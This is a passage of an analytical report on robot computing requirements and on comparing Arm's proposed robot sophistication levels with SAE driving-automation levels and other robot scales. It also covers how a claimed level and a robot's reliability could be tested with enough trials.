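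A server can also spread its cost over many robots. Adamopoulos and colleagues built a system called Robion, which ran eight models on one server with four processors. It served up to 64 robots and delivered at least 98% of answers on time. At two calls a second, a robot could still get a late answer every 25 seconds on average, so it has to handle delays routinely. If the server fails, all 64 robots lose their model.

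A robot that loses its connection can continue briefly using the movements it has already received. With 50 movements at 20 a second, it could continue for 2.5 seconds, and the hospital robot would travel 3.75 meters on old information. A designer has to decide how many of these movements the robot may make before it slows down. Hospitals may object to sending pictures of patients to a remote data center, which is another reason Xu and colleagues give for computing on board.

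Jiang and colleagues found that splitting one model between the robot and a server is usually slower than keeping the whole model on the robot, because the server has to send over the large model's intermediate results. This takes about 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G. It works better to always keep the motor control and safety loops on the robot and run only the slow reasoning loop elsewhere.

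### Is integration the bottleneck?

All these loops share sensors, memory and processors, so one loop can easily delay another. In Arm's white paper, Pecora attributes a robot's capability to how perception, reasoning, planning, control and safety work together. For example, a larger model may do a task better but also puts more demands on memory, bandwidth and scheduling, according to Arm's summary of the paper. Arm is building a robotics laboratory in Austin to study what one of its job notices calls the "science of integration". The company has a commercial reason to stress integration, since it designs many of the processors that coordinate a robot's other parts.

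Independent researchers also report that integration is difficult. In *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026), members of a robotics consortium recall that software for recognizing faces, gestures and speech was already improving quickly when they began work in 2022. The difficult part was combining this software into a robot that could understand a situation and respond coherently, while letting each partner replace its own component without disrupting the others. *Lifelong Robot Recomposition via Persistent Categorical Modeling* (2026), from the University of Texas at Austin, calls robotic integration "notoriously difficult". In *Deployment Is Not Destiny* (2026), Swanbeck, Salfity and colleagues present a framework that lets people without expertise add software, hardware or computing power to a robot in minutes, a job that often takes an expert hours by hand. But all of these researchers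 build integration tools, so they are likely to see integration as the main problem.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides better evidence because it tested different ways of connecting a model to a robot. Language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or used simple orientation tools. Even a capable model evidently needs suitable controls to operate a robot.

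But better models have also produced large gains. Playground reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised the top score in its index by 281 points over eight days in November 2026. On the index's scale, that multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by about five, and robot hardware can't have changed much in that time. Part of the gain may come from integration, because these models control robots by writing code, and a model that is better at coding may write a better connection to the robot. Playground found, however, that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 382 points higher than expected from its coding ability. It believes developers are now training their models specifically for robots.

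Rivière and Denain of the research group Epoch AI find that companies already use robots commercially for navigation, including food delivery in several cities, but not for most industrial and household tasks. Delivery robots also have to combine sensors, planning, motors and safety, and their makers have integrated these well enough to put the robots on the street. The slower progress on other tasks therefore probably has a lot to do with how hard it is to handle objects.

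The evidence supports Pecora's view that a good model isn't enough. It is less clear that integration limits robots as much as model quality does, since nobody in this work varied both and compared the effects. The balance probably differs between robots. A robot whose model answers too late needs better integration rather than a better model, and the reverse is true if the model doesn't understand the task.

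### Does a higher level need more computing?

Within one family of models, more accurate versions often need more computing power. Jiang and colleagues calculated how fast hypothetical larger versions of π0 would run, reasoning that larger models tend to be more accurate. On the Jetson Thor, the original, with 2.7 billion weights, could answer 19 times a second. A version with 16.7 billion could answer only about twice a second, and one with 81 billion wouldn't fit in memory. Even a B100 could run the largest version only 9.6 times a second.

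Across different designs, the link nearly disappears. Xu and colleagues found that the number of weights explained at most 15% of the variation in delay. Two of their models, GR00T N1.7 and VLA-0, are of similar size, with 3.1 and 3.8 billion weights, but VLA-0 took 53 times as long. It writes out its movements as 208 pieces of text, one after another, at about 30 milliseconds each:

208 × 0.03 ≈ 6.2 seconds.

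GR00T refines a whole group of movements together in a few steps. Xu and colleagues made π0.5 run 7.2 times faster on the same Jetson by improving the software and storing the model's numbers less precisely.

Explicit reasoning, the ability most closely associated with RL4, is still slow. Two of the tested models write out their reasoning before they act, which takes about 91% of their time. Without it, each call would be roughly 11 times faster. But a robot doesn't have to reason before every movement, and the delay may hardly matter if it reasons only when it receives a new order.

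General-purpose models are the most expensive way to get this ability. Playground reports that the best one completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a set of real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115, most of it spent on failed attempts. A single attempt works out at about 3 minutes and $12, so the cost per completed task would fall sharply if the model succeeded more often, even if it ran no faster.

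Old hardware can also support fairly sophisticated behavior. GEdgeBot's developers built it around a retired AI computer from an earlier generation. The chip still worked, but their main constraint was its outdated software support, which forced them to combine components that needed different software versions.

The six requirements don't all rise with the level. For example, a fast, precise RL0 machine may need stricter timing than an RL4 robot that sorts laundry. The table below shows what each level would probably add, based on the level names, not on figures from Arm.

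| Level | Likely demand on the computers |
|---|---|
| RL0 | Predictable timing, with little memory |
| RL1 | Memory for a world model, and bursts of computing before the robot moves |
| RL2 | Corrections or new plans during movement, so calculations have deadlines |
| RL3 | Continuous recognition of people and activities, often from several cameras |
| RL4 | Memory for a large model, and time for it to reason |
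| RL5 | Storage for experience, computing for training, and a safe way to install updates |

RL5 could need the most computing of any level, but much of it can be done away from the robot, as RISE's imagined practice was. A robot might reach RL5 with the computer it had at RL2 if it sent its experience to a data center every night and received a new policy of the same size each morning.

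## Driving-automation levels and other robot scales

Arm names the SAE levels as the model for its scale. The SAE levels rank autonomy, based on how a person and a car's software divide the work of driving, while Arm's levels rank sophistication. Several other organizations have published robot scales since 2025, mostly with similar numbering, so a buyer comparing brochures may find "level 3" used with several meanings.

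### What the SAE levels rank

SAE International, an association of engineers, first published its standard J3016 in 2014 and revised it with the International Organization for Standardization in 2021. A driving-automation system's level under J3016 depends on who performs the driving task, who takes over if something fails, and the conditions in which the system can be used.

The driving task includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing a destination. Taking over, which the standard calls fallback, means either driving on or bringing the car to a safe stop. The conditions, called the operational design domain, may limit the system to certain roads, speeds, weather or times of day.

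| SAE level | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road | Takes over on failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Anywhere a person could drive |

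When German regulators approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in 2021, it could drive a car at up to 60 kilometers an hour in dense traffic on suitable motorways. It did all the driving within those limits, but the driver had to be ready to take over on request, so it was a Level 3 system. The driver couldn't use it on a country road, so the level applies to the feature in use rather than to the car.

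The manufacturer assigns the driving-automation level according to what it designed the feature to do. Nobody measures the feature's performance to set the level, so "Level 4" doesn't mean that a car drives well.

### Why an RL0 robot can be more autonomous than an RL4 robot

J3016 covers only road vehicles, but the same three criteria are easy to apply to the drilling job. Suppose an RL0 arm works behind a light curtain and receives only aligned parts. It does the whole job without needing anyone to watch it, and if a part jams, it stops safely and sounds an alarm. In a car, that division of work would be Level 4, because the machine handles both the task and the fallback under limited conditions.

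An RL4 arm on trial in the next cell can interpret the shift manager's vague orders, but it sometimes picks the wrong batch, so an engineer watches every movement with a hand on the stop button. A car that needed this much supervision would be Level 2, so the more sophisticated robot is the less autonomous of the two.

Some RL0 machines already run unattended. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has for years run parts of its factories with the lights off while robots build other robots. But according to TBPN Digest's *The five-level robotics autonomy framework* (2025), many factories shut down their programmed robots during lunch breaks, although in theory the machines could run around the clock.

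A safe stop also counts differently on the two scales. A Level 4 car that pulls over safely after a fault has done what its level requires. A robot arm that stops safely whenever a part lies at an odd angle has also handled the fallback, but it stays at RL0 because it hasn't adapted.

Sophistication and autonomy tend to rise together in busy places. For example, a robot that can replan around a parked bed needs less help in a hospital corridor than one that can't. But the owner can also increase a robot's autonomy by simplifying its surroundings, as with the aligned parts, without changing its RL level.

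The caption in Henry's announcement contains the phrase "stages of autonomy", so someone who knows the car levels might assume that an RL4 robot, like a Level 4 car, needs no human backup. Removing the supervisor on that assumption could be dangerous. J3016 advises against calling cars "autonomous", partly because the word can hide how much a vehicle depends on outside help.

### What the SAE levels achieved and where they fall short

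Before the SAE levels became common, Germany's highway research institute and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, each had its own scale. NHTSA replaced its five levels with SAE's six in 2016. California's rules for automated vehicles apply to Levels 3 to 5, and since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving systems at Level 2 or above.

Regulators can use the levels this way because responsibility for watching the road passes from a person at Level 2 to the system at Level 3. Arm's scale has no equivalent step, so a lawmaker who wants to require a person on duty near certain robots can't write that rule by choosing an RL level.

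Level 3 is the most criticized of the six. The driver may look away from the road but has to take over when the system signals, and people need time to do that. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there was no emergency. At 100 kilometers an hour, a car travels about 53 to 714 meters in that time.

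The levels also leave out how much a system can do. A shuttle that drives slowly along one fixed street and a robotaxi that covers a whole city can both be Level 4. Since the manufacturer's design intent determines the level, a company can choose a low one. In 2020 Tesla told California's motor-vehicle department that its software for city streets was a Level 2 feature. The software could steer, brake and make turns, but a driver had to supervise it, so the rules for Levels 3 to 5 didn't apply.

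Many drivers don't understand what their systems can do, either. In a 2022 survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 53% of people who used General Motors' Super Cruise and 42% of those who used Tesla's Autopilot, both Level 2 systems, said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. These results cast doubt on the website Robots in Life's assertion that everyone knows what "Level 2" means. Product names and advertising probably caused much of the confusion, but the levels evidently didn't prevent it. In 2023 the leaders of the chip company Mobileye proposed replacing the numbers with plain descriptions of whether drivers must keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

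Most of these problems could affect Arm's scale too, since makers also assign its levels themselves. The scale avoids the awkward handover at Level 3 of driving automation only because its own levels don't mention handovers.

### Autonomy belongs to the software

The Foundation for American Innovation treats autonomy as a property of the software that controls a robot's movements, not of the robot's hardware. The same robot can have different levels of autonomy depending on which software it runs.

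The foundation divides a robot's work into motions, actions and tasks. Closing a gripper is a motion, picking up a plate is an action made of several motions, and loading the dishwasher is a task made of several actions. This gives three levels:

- Non-autonomous: a person decides every motion, either in advance through a program or live by remote control.
- Low autonomy: the software works out the motions, but a person has specified all the possible sequences of actions.
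- High autonomy: the software also works out the actions, such as which plates to pick up and where to put them.

A four-legged robot's autonomy can depend heavily on its software. In *Quadruped State of The Market* (2025), Knuhtsen, Patel and Ciminelli judge that the software Unitree supplies with its robots probably doesn't go much beyond programmed actions and remote control. Other companies, including FieldAI and Skild AI, sell software that lets four-legged robots find their own way around a site. Installing it can give a non-autonomous robot low or even high autonomy without any change to the hardware. A label would therefore need to include the software version as well as the robot's model number.

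The foundation's idea of autonomy also differs from SAE's. The foundation considers who planned the robot's movements, so a programmed arm that runs all night behind a fence is non-autonomous because a person chose its movements beforehand. The same arm would rank high by SAE's criteria because nobody has to watch it.

The foundation's levels are therefore closer to Arm's, but they don't follow the same order. The RL1 drilling arm that decides to lay a part on the bench and grip the other end has invented a sequence of actions, which makes it highly autonomous. An RL2 arm that corrects its aim and replans its path, but always follows the same sequence, has only low autonomy.

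Hardware still limits what a robot can do, whatever its software. In *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (2026), Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki report that Unitree's original G1 humanoid could hold 2 kilograms with outstretched arms for only a few seconds before needing about half an hour to cool down. No new control policy would have let that robot unload 15-kilogram boxes from a truck all day. Unitree has since improved the motors.

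### China's scales for humanoids

In May 2025, more than a year before Arm published its scale, the China Institute of Electronics released T/CIE 298-2025, which grades the intelligence of humanoid robots. It is a group standard, which in China means a voluntary standard from an association. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center led the drafting, and according to 李, the robot makers UBTech and Unitree also took part.

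The standard has five levels, L1 to L5, and four dimensions. China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025) describes the dimensions as follows:

- Perception and cognition: gathering information about the surroundings and the robot's own state, and making sense of it.
- Decision-making and learning: reasoning, planning tasks and changing decisions as conditions change.
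- Execution and performance: controlling joints and hands, keeping balance, navigating and carrying out complex movements.
- Collaboration and interaction: communicating and working safely with people, other robots and the surroundings.

The standard breaks these down into 22 primary indicators. It also includes more than 100 definitions, a baseline for safety and a guide to typical uses. Its dimensions overlap a good deal with Arm's capability profile.

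A 2025 draft standard from the Shanghai artificial intelligence industry association, *人形机器人数据集应用 第 1 部分*, builds on T/CIE 298-2025. It grades data for training humanoids to do housework and lists T/CIE 298-2025 as a normative reference, meaning that readers need the earlier standard to apply the new one.

中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry issued five humanoid robot standards on 16 November 2026, including one on evaluating intelligence. This official successor to the earlier scale keeps the four dimensions but has six levels, L0 to L5, and took effect on publication, according to the finance portal 中财网. As an industry standard, it has a higher official status than a group standard.

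The extra level could cause confusion. L3 was the middle of five levels in the 2025 standard and is now the fourth of six. L3 may mean much the same as before if the drafters only added L0 below the old levels, but if they redrew the boundaries, a humanoid rated L3 in 2025 may not be L3 now. The new range also matches Arm's and SAE's, so the three scales are even easier to mix up.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) describes a ministry draft that calls for standard methods of grading humanoids' capabilities. China has approved its first six national humanoid standards, which take effect in 2027. According to the appliance-industry site 家电网, they address questions such as what makes a humanoid smart enough.

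Robot makers have their own scales too. In May 2026 Peng Zhihui, co-founder and chief technology officer of the Chinese company AgiBot, proposed another L1-to-L5 scale. It considers a robot's body and three kinds of intelligence, for moving, interacting and working. 李 reports that robots at L1 and L2 mostly follow rules, run automated routines or help with particular skills. At L3, a robot can work autonomously in a particular kind of setting, which AgiBot regards as the decisive change. 李 doesn't explain how L4 and L5 differ.

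AgiBot says its levels should help determine whether a robot is ready for a real workflow. This is more practical than ranking intelligence for its own sake, and L3 is a sensible place to put the main boundary. But "scene-level autonomy" depends heavily on the scene, since a robot that can work by itself at a tidy packing table may be unable to do so in a crowded shop.

### Levels tied to profit

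In July 2025, Ciminelli, Ryu and Ghilduta published *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* with analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis. The paper defines five levels based on commercial viability, not just on what a robot can do in a laboratory. To qualify for a level, a robot has to be reliable, and fast enough to justify its cost.

TBPN Digest summarizes the five levels, and SemiAnalysis gives a one-line description of the state of each:

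| Level | What the robot can do | State in mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repeats programmed movements | Used for hundreds of jobs |
| 1 | Uses a camera to pick up and place varied objects | In use, but expensive |
| 2 | Finds its way around large sites and inspects them | In use |
| 3 | Handles objects in low-skill jobs | Promising early pilots |
| 4 | Does delicate work that depends on force, such as opening a medicine bottle | In research |

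Although described in terms of "autonomy", the levels mostly rank kinds of work. Level 3 can include a robot with a remote operator. TBPN Digest says one person could monitor several robots and step in when needed.

Two robots at the same Arm level can look alike to a visitor but differ in reliability, which can decide whether a robot is viable. Suppose two such robots each pick 600 items an hour while running, and each failed pick stops the line for six minutes. The first succeeds 99% of the time, so it fails six times in every 600 picks. That adds 36 minutes of stoppages to each hour of picking and cuts the real rate to 375 items an hour. The second succeeds 99.99% of the time, so it fails once in 10,000 picks and its real rate is about 596 items an hour.

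A robot that can only walk a route and report what it detects may be worth having, even if the site keeps some of its guards, because guards are expensive. Knuhtsen, Patel and Ciminelli estimate that guarding a site around the clock costs $250,000 to $450,000 a year, while renting a Western four-legged robot costs about $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year.

On a scale based on profit, a robot can become viable without getting any better. According to Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, Unitree cut its pre-tax price for a G1 from more than $50,000 to $27,300 in 12 to 18 months. A job that was unprofitable at the old price might be profitable at the new one. The same robot might also be viable in a country with high wages but not in one with low wages. Accounting for prices and wages makes the scale useful for investors, but a poor way to describe a robot's behavior.

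TBPN Digest also uses the levels to criticize humanoid demonstrations. It says many show Level 1 work, moving simple objects from one place to another, while the companies claim Level 4 or even Level 5, which the scale doesn't have.

### Matching a humanoid to a job

Fraunhofer IPA's scale starts from the job a buyer wants done. In *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator* (2026), Jordan, Kraus and colleagues rate the maturity of 18 capabilities from 0 to 4, in four categories: mobility and locomotion, manipulation, cognition, and safety and security. At level 0, the robot lacks the capability or has only a fixed version that can't handle variation. At level 4, which the researchers call visionary, it matches or exceeds people, even in unfamiliar and changing conditions.

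Fraunhofer HNFIZ, the group of research centers the project belongs to, says the driving-automation levels broadly inspired the tool. But the tool works more like Arm's capability profile, because it rates each of a robot's capabilities separately. Jordan and colleagues agree with Grisenthwaite that higher isn't always better. They say many profitable jobs need only fairly low maturity, as long as the robot is reliable and safe.

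They rated four jobs:

| Job | Mobility | Manipulation | Cognition | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading and unloading trucks | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Picking orders in a warehouse | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Loading and unloading machines | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Basic maintenance | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The drilling job belongs in the third row. Truck unloading is much harder because boxes may have shifted, softened or gotten wet on the way, the floor may be uneven, the light may be poor, and people may be working nearby.

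Each number in the table is the highest level that the job requires for any capability in the category. A buyer who compares only such summaries can be misled. Suppose a job requires level 3 in force perception and level 1 in grasp planning, and a robot has the reverse. Summarized by their highest level, both get a 3 for manipulation, but the robot will crush the parts. The buyer needs to compare all 18 capabilities to avoid this.

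The researchers then rated a robot, Unitree's G1, on the same chart as the jobs. They found it well advanced in parts of mobility but significantly short of what industry needs. It comes with software for walking, balancing and some basic arm movements. Customers have to develop nearly everything else or find someone who can.

The tool rates the complete system, which can include special grippers, outside sensors, and remote computers and operators as well as the robot. A hospital or factory buys all of these together, so the system is probably the most useful thing to rate. But a good rating then applies to only one installation, so the next customer can't count on it.

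### The scales side by side

Tongji University's *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* describes a scale with levels L1 to L4 for humanoids and G1 to G5 for the AI that runs them. The G levels are unrelated to the name of Unitree's G1 robot. The consultancy BCG, in *How physical AI is reshaping robotics today*, reserves its top level for robots that use a causal model of the world to predict outcomes. A robot that plans with a world model can rank as low as RL1 on Arm's scale, although BCG means a much richer kind of model. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* rates tasks instead of robots, from those still beyond laboratory robots to those that robots already do commercially.

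The table compares the main scales with Arm's. Arm's own boundary for RL3 may differ from the plain reading given here.

| Scale | Date | What it ranks | Levels | What level 3 means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | September 2026 | Sophistication of behavior | RL0 to RL5 | The robot takes people and circumstances into account |
| SAE | 2014, revised 2021 | Division of driving between person and system | 0 to 5 | The system drives in limited conditions, and a person takes over on request |
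| T/CIE 298-2025 | May 2025 | Humanoid intelligence in four dimensions | L1 to L5 | The middle of five levels |
| China's industry standard | November 2026 | The same four dimensions | L0 to L5 | The fourth of six levels |
| AgiBot | May 2026 | A robot's body and three kinds of intelligence | L1 to L5 | The robot works autonomously in one kind of setting |
| SemiAnalysis | July 2025 | Kinds of work that robots can do profitably | 0 to 4 | Low-skill handling of objects |
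| Fraunhofer IPA | March 2026 | Maturity of 18 capabilities | 0 to 4 | One capability is a step below human ability |
| Foundation for American Innovation | July 2026 | Who plans the robot's motions and actions | Three, without numbers | Not applicable |

Only SAE's Level 3 specifies whether a person has to be ready to take over, so applying its meaning to the other scales would be a guess.

### One robot, several levels

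The G1 is useful for comparison because two of these organizations have studied it and seem to disagree. In March 2026, Jordan and colleagues found few real uses for it apart from dance shows and boxing matches. Three months later, Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki argued that it was becoming commercially viable, with probably more than 250 Unitree robots doing paid work.

Both can be right. Unitree was about to ship its 10,000th humanoid, so even if all 250 working robots were humanoids, they would make up only about one in 40 of those shipped. A G1 at work also usually runs added software, while the Fraunhofer team emphasized how little the robot can do as delivered.

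A hypothetical G1 that moves light parcels from a table to warehouse shelves shows how the scales differ. In version A, the robot picks up a parcel again if the parcel slips, and finds a new path if something is in the way. Programmers have fixed the order of its steps, and it treats everyone it meets as an obstacle. An operator watches it all the time.

In version B, the software for handling parcels is the same, but the warehouse closes the aisle to people. The robot also detects its own faults and sits down safely if it can't continue, so nobody has to watch it.

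In version C, the operator is back and the aisle is open. A new policy can act on a vague request, such as putting the heavy parcels wherever they won't crush anything.

The ratings below follow the published descriptions and don't come from the organizations themselves.

| Scale | A: supervised | B: unsupervised | C: supervised, follows vague requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | RL2 | RL2 | RL4 |
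| SAE's criteria, applied to a robot | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Low autonomy | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
| AgiBot | L2 | Perhaps L3 | L2 or L3 |
| SemiAnalysis | 3, if it pays | 3, and more likely to pay | 3, if it pays |
| Fraunhofer IPA | Four separate ratings | Similar, but the job needs less safety | Higher for task planning |
| China's two standards | Depends on the indicators | Similar to A | Higher for decision-making |

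Version A is at level 2 on both Arm's scale and SAE's, but for unrelated reasons. It is RL2 because it adapts when a parcel slips, and SAE Level 2 because an operator watches it. Removing the operator changes only its SAE level, while teaching it to interpret requests changes only its Arm level.

A warehouse manager who wants to save on staff would choose version B, which has the lower RL level. A manager who keeps changing the shelves might prefer version C and accept the cost of an operator. An RL level alone wouldn't help either manager much, and "level 3" with no other details in a brochure could describe any of the three.

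### What Arm adds and what others do better

Arm's scale covers more kinds of robots than most others. The Chinese standards and Fraunhofer's tool are for humanoids, and SAE's levels are for road vehicles. A company that uses fixed arms, delivery carts and four-legged inspection robots could in principle describe them all with Arm's framework. The Foundation for American Innovation's scheme is nearly as broad, but it excludes drones and anything that moves through water. It also has no equivalent of Arm's capability profile.

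Arm also plans to connect a robot's behavior to latency, memory and the other demands on its computers. The foundation covers this briefly, saying that low-autonomy robots typically add a small graphics processor for their cameras and that high-autonomy ones need hardware that can run AI models on board. Arm's list of requirements is much more detailed, and could be useful to chip designers and robot makers once it includes figures.

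Combining a level with a profile is less original, since T/CIE 298-2025 already had both levels and dimensions. Arm says it doesn't want to replace existing standards, so it could adopt some of their better parts.

Fraunhofer's rating of jobs is the most useful of these. A factory manager can look up machine loading, see that it needs level 2 in each category, and look for a robot that meets those requirements. Arm's manifesto has no worked example like this.

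China's approach is more specific about evidence. Its 2025 standard has indicators, and a separate standard, YD/T 6770-2026, covers how to test robots in simulation and in the real world. 郭倩 (2026) reports in *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* that the testing standard specifies the environment, the tasks, the procedure and how to calculate the results. SemiAnalysis pays more attention to speed and cost, which Arm's levels leave out. The foundation has written definitions that lawmakers could put directly into a bill.

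Arm has so far borrowed mainly the idea of a common vocabulary and the numbers 0 to 5 from SAE. The three criteria behind SAE's numbers would be more valuable to borrow. A data sheet for version B of the warehouse robot could then read "RL2, works unsupervised in closed aisles, stops safely on its own, and needs a person to restart it". The manager could use this longer description to decide whom to employ.

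## How a claimed level could be tested

On its page about the framework, Arm promises "evidence-backed claims" and a shared language that can "consistently explain, measure, and compare" robots. The page doesn't name a test, a pass mark or anyone who would check the results. Any such details would be in the documentation Arm offers for download. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The six level names don't provide either, though at least one supporter, Gravis Robotics chief executive Ryan Luke Johns, already calls the framework "a common benchmark for real-world execution".

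### What a tester would change

A test for a level has to change something that only a robot at that level can handle, and keep everything else the same. The tests in the table are suggestions based on the earlier plain reading of the level names, and don't come from Arm.

| Level | What the tester changes | How a weaker robot could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| RL0 | Only the inputs the robot was built for | It replays a recording, and the parts happen to arrive on time |
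| RL1 | The layout or goal, before the robot starts | An engineer wrote a rule for that layout |
| RL2 | Something in the scene, partway through the job | It repeats one motion until the motion works |
| RL3 | The people or the situation, but not the objects | It slows down near anyone at all |
| RL4 | The goal, which is unfamiliar or vague | The instruction contains a hint that solves the problem |
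| RL5 | The robot's experience, with scores before and after on tasks it hasn't practiced | The maker installs a better model in between |

Tests for RL0 already exist. ARRNet's *Robot Arm Rigid Body Grasping Tests* (2025), a British procedure for farm robots, has an arm pick single objects at orientations common in fruit harvesting. Repeated trials measure how accurately and consistently the arm reaches each position. The procedure is related to ISO 9283, a long-standing standard for measuring the performance of industrial arms.

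For RL1, the tester should choose the layouts after the maker has handed over the robot, so that engineers cannot prepare for them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) publish the scoring layouts for *RoboDojo*, a benchmark for two-armed robots, so that developers can reproduce the results. They also run each official entry on hidden layouts to catch policies tuned to the public ones.

An RL2 test must run in real time. In Anthropic's experiments, described in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), the simulator paused while the language models were thinking. This is a fair way to test whether a model can choose a good movement, but it rules out pushing the bin away while the model is thinking. The tester must also record how long the robot takes, because a robot can recover from a disturbance and still be too slow to use. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini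 4* describes an experiment in a simulated benchmark, RoboColiseum, that removed the feedback on how far each movement had missed. Success at following instructions fell only from 90% to 80%, but the average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58.

RL3 is the hardest level to test with existing tools. RoboDojo covers generalization, memory, precision, long tasks and open-ended instructions, but none of these concerns the people around the robot. A tester could use the two situations suggested earlier, with a passer-by or a cleaner beside the same bin, but would have to write down the right response to each beforehand, because people could easily disagree afterwards about what was "appropriate". The first trials should probably use dummies.

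At RL4, the tester has to separate understanding from handling. In RoboColiseum, a model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When instructed to hold the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. If the tester had included that hint from the start, nobody would have noticed the gap. Pairing exact and vague instructions, as suggested earlier, would reveal such gaps. If the robot succeeds in 60% of attempts with exact instructions and 55% with vague ones, it interprets instructions well and most of its failures come from handling.

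Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) comes closest to a test for RL5. A language model controls a simulated Unitree G1 and gets five practice episodes at each task, each in a different scene. It can keep only the notes and code it wrote. It is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, starting each one with a fresh copy of those files. To meet the strict reading of RL5, the test would also need to score the model before it practices and include tasks it hasn't practiced.

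### From a demonstration to a working day

Schneider-Kraus of Bosch Robotics complains that people describe demonstration robots and working robots in the same words. The two differ mainly in how often they have to succeed and in who chooses the attempts.

Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, advises readers to ignore demonstration videos. A video may show the one success after 99 failures, the maker may have arranged the scene to avoid trouble, and editing can make the robot look faster than it is. A robot that succeeds once in 10 attempts has about a 90% chance of producing a perfect video within 22 takes.

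A plant counts every attempt. If the drilling arm succeeds 99% of the time, a worker has to sort out a failure about every 13 minutes. At 99.9%, there are three or four failures in an eight-hour shift.

Some companies have published evidence from longer runs. According to Epoch AI, Figure released an hour of unedited video in which its humanoid sorted packages with a claimed accuracy of 95%, at about a quarter of a worker's speed. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, with a success rate of 99.4%. The company's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. About 2,000 towels were rejected, but a laundry manager can plan for a known failure rate. The towels and napkins were simple and uniform, so these results don't show whether the robots could handle a household's mixed washing.

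### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the arm fails with probability p on each load, and one load doesn't affect the next. The chance of n loads without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For a small p, the solution is close to

p ≈ 3/n.

An engineer who sees no failures in n trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, a run this clean would happen less than one time in 20. Supporting a claim of 99% reliability takes about 300 clean trials, and 99.9% takes about 3,000. A few failures don't rule the claim out, but they make the test longer:

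| Failures during the test | Trials needed for 99% | Trials needed for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

By the same method, DYNA's 24-hour run, which had about five failures in 850 napkins, supports a failure rate below roughly 1.2%. A hospital robot that takes ten minutes per delivery would need 500 hours to make 3,000 deliveries, compared with less than seven hours for the drilling arm.

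The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance and report every run. A robot that fails once in 100 loads has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. If its maker repeats the test 20 times without reporting it, the chance of at least one clean run is about 64%. A rule that permits no failures can also reject a good robot. One that fails only once in 1,000 loads would still fail at least once in about a quarter of 300-load tests, which is a reason to allow one or two failures.

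Most robot benchmarks use far fewer trials. RoboDojo gives each policy ten attempts at each real task. Ten successes out of ten support only the claim that the success rate is at least about 74%, and thirty out of thirty raise that to about 90%. So few trials are enough to rank policies that mostly fail, but not to approve a robot for a factory.

Comparing two conditions requires even more trials. If a robot succeeds in 90% of attempts when the layout is familiar and 80% when it is new, the tester needs about 200 trials of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A full set of tests for five or six levels could easily require thousands of trials, which a small robot maker may not be able to afford.

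EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) reports a mid-sized test in which a team had Claude Opus 5.5 develop programs for a two-armed robot, then ran eight tasks 30 times each without the model. The success rate was 92.1%. If all eight tasks were equally hard, the true rate would probably lie between 88% and 95%, so the trials are fairly convincing evidence that the robot is useful and that it isn't 99% reliable. They are weak evidence of the robot's level, since the finished programs, like a frozen ENPIRE policy, might work at RL0.

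### Why changing conditions weaken the result

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial independently samples the conditions the robot will meet at work, but real trials tend to come in batches. If the arm works for 30 days without a failure, making 100 loads a day, the test includes 3,000 successful loads. But if failures depend on each morning's delivery of parts, the test has sampled only 30 deliveries, and as many as one delivery in 10 could still contain parts that the arm can't handle.

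The failure rate also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the arm fails on one dry part in 1,000 and one oily part in five. If 1% of the test parts are oily, its overall failure rate is about 0.3%. A customer whose parts are 30% oily would see the same robot fail about 6% of the time, so an accurate test report could still mislead that customer.

Current robot policies are very sensitive to such changes. Chen and colleagues scored 30 policies in simulated scenes like those in the policies' training data, and again with different backgrounds, lighting, objects and clutter. The best policy in the familiar scenes dropped from 22 points out of 100 to 1.6. π0.5, the starting point for RISE, dropped from 21 to 6. *Introducing PhAIL*, which presents a picking benchmark on real robots, reports that changes a human operator wouldn't notice were "the difference between half-working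 and barely working" for the models.

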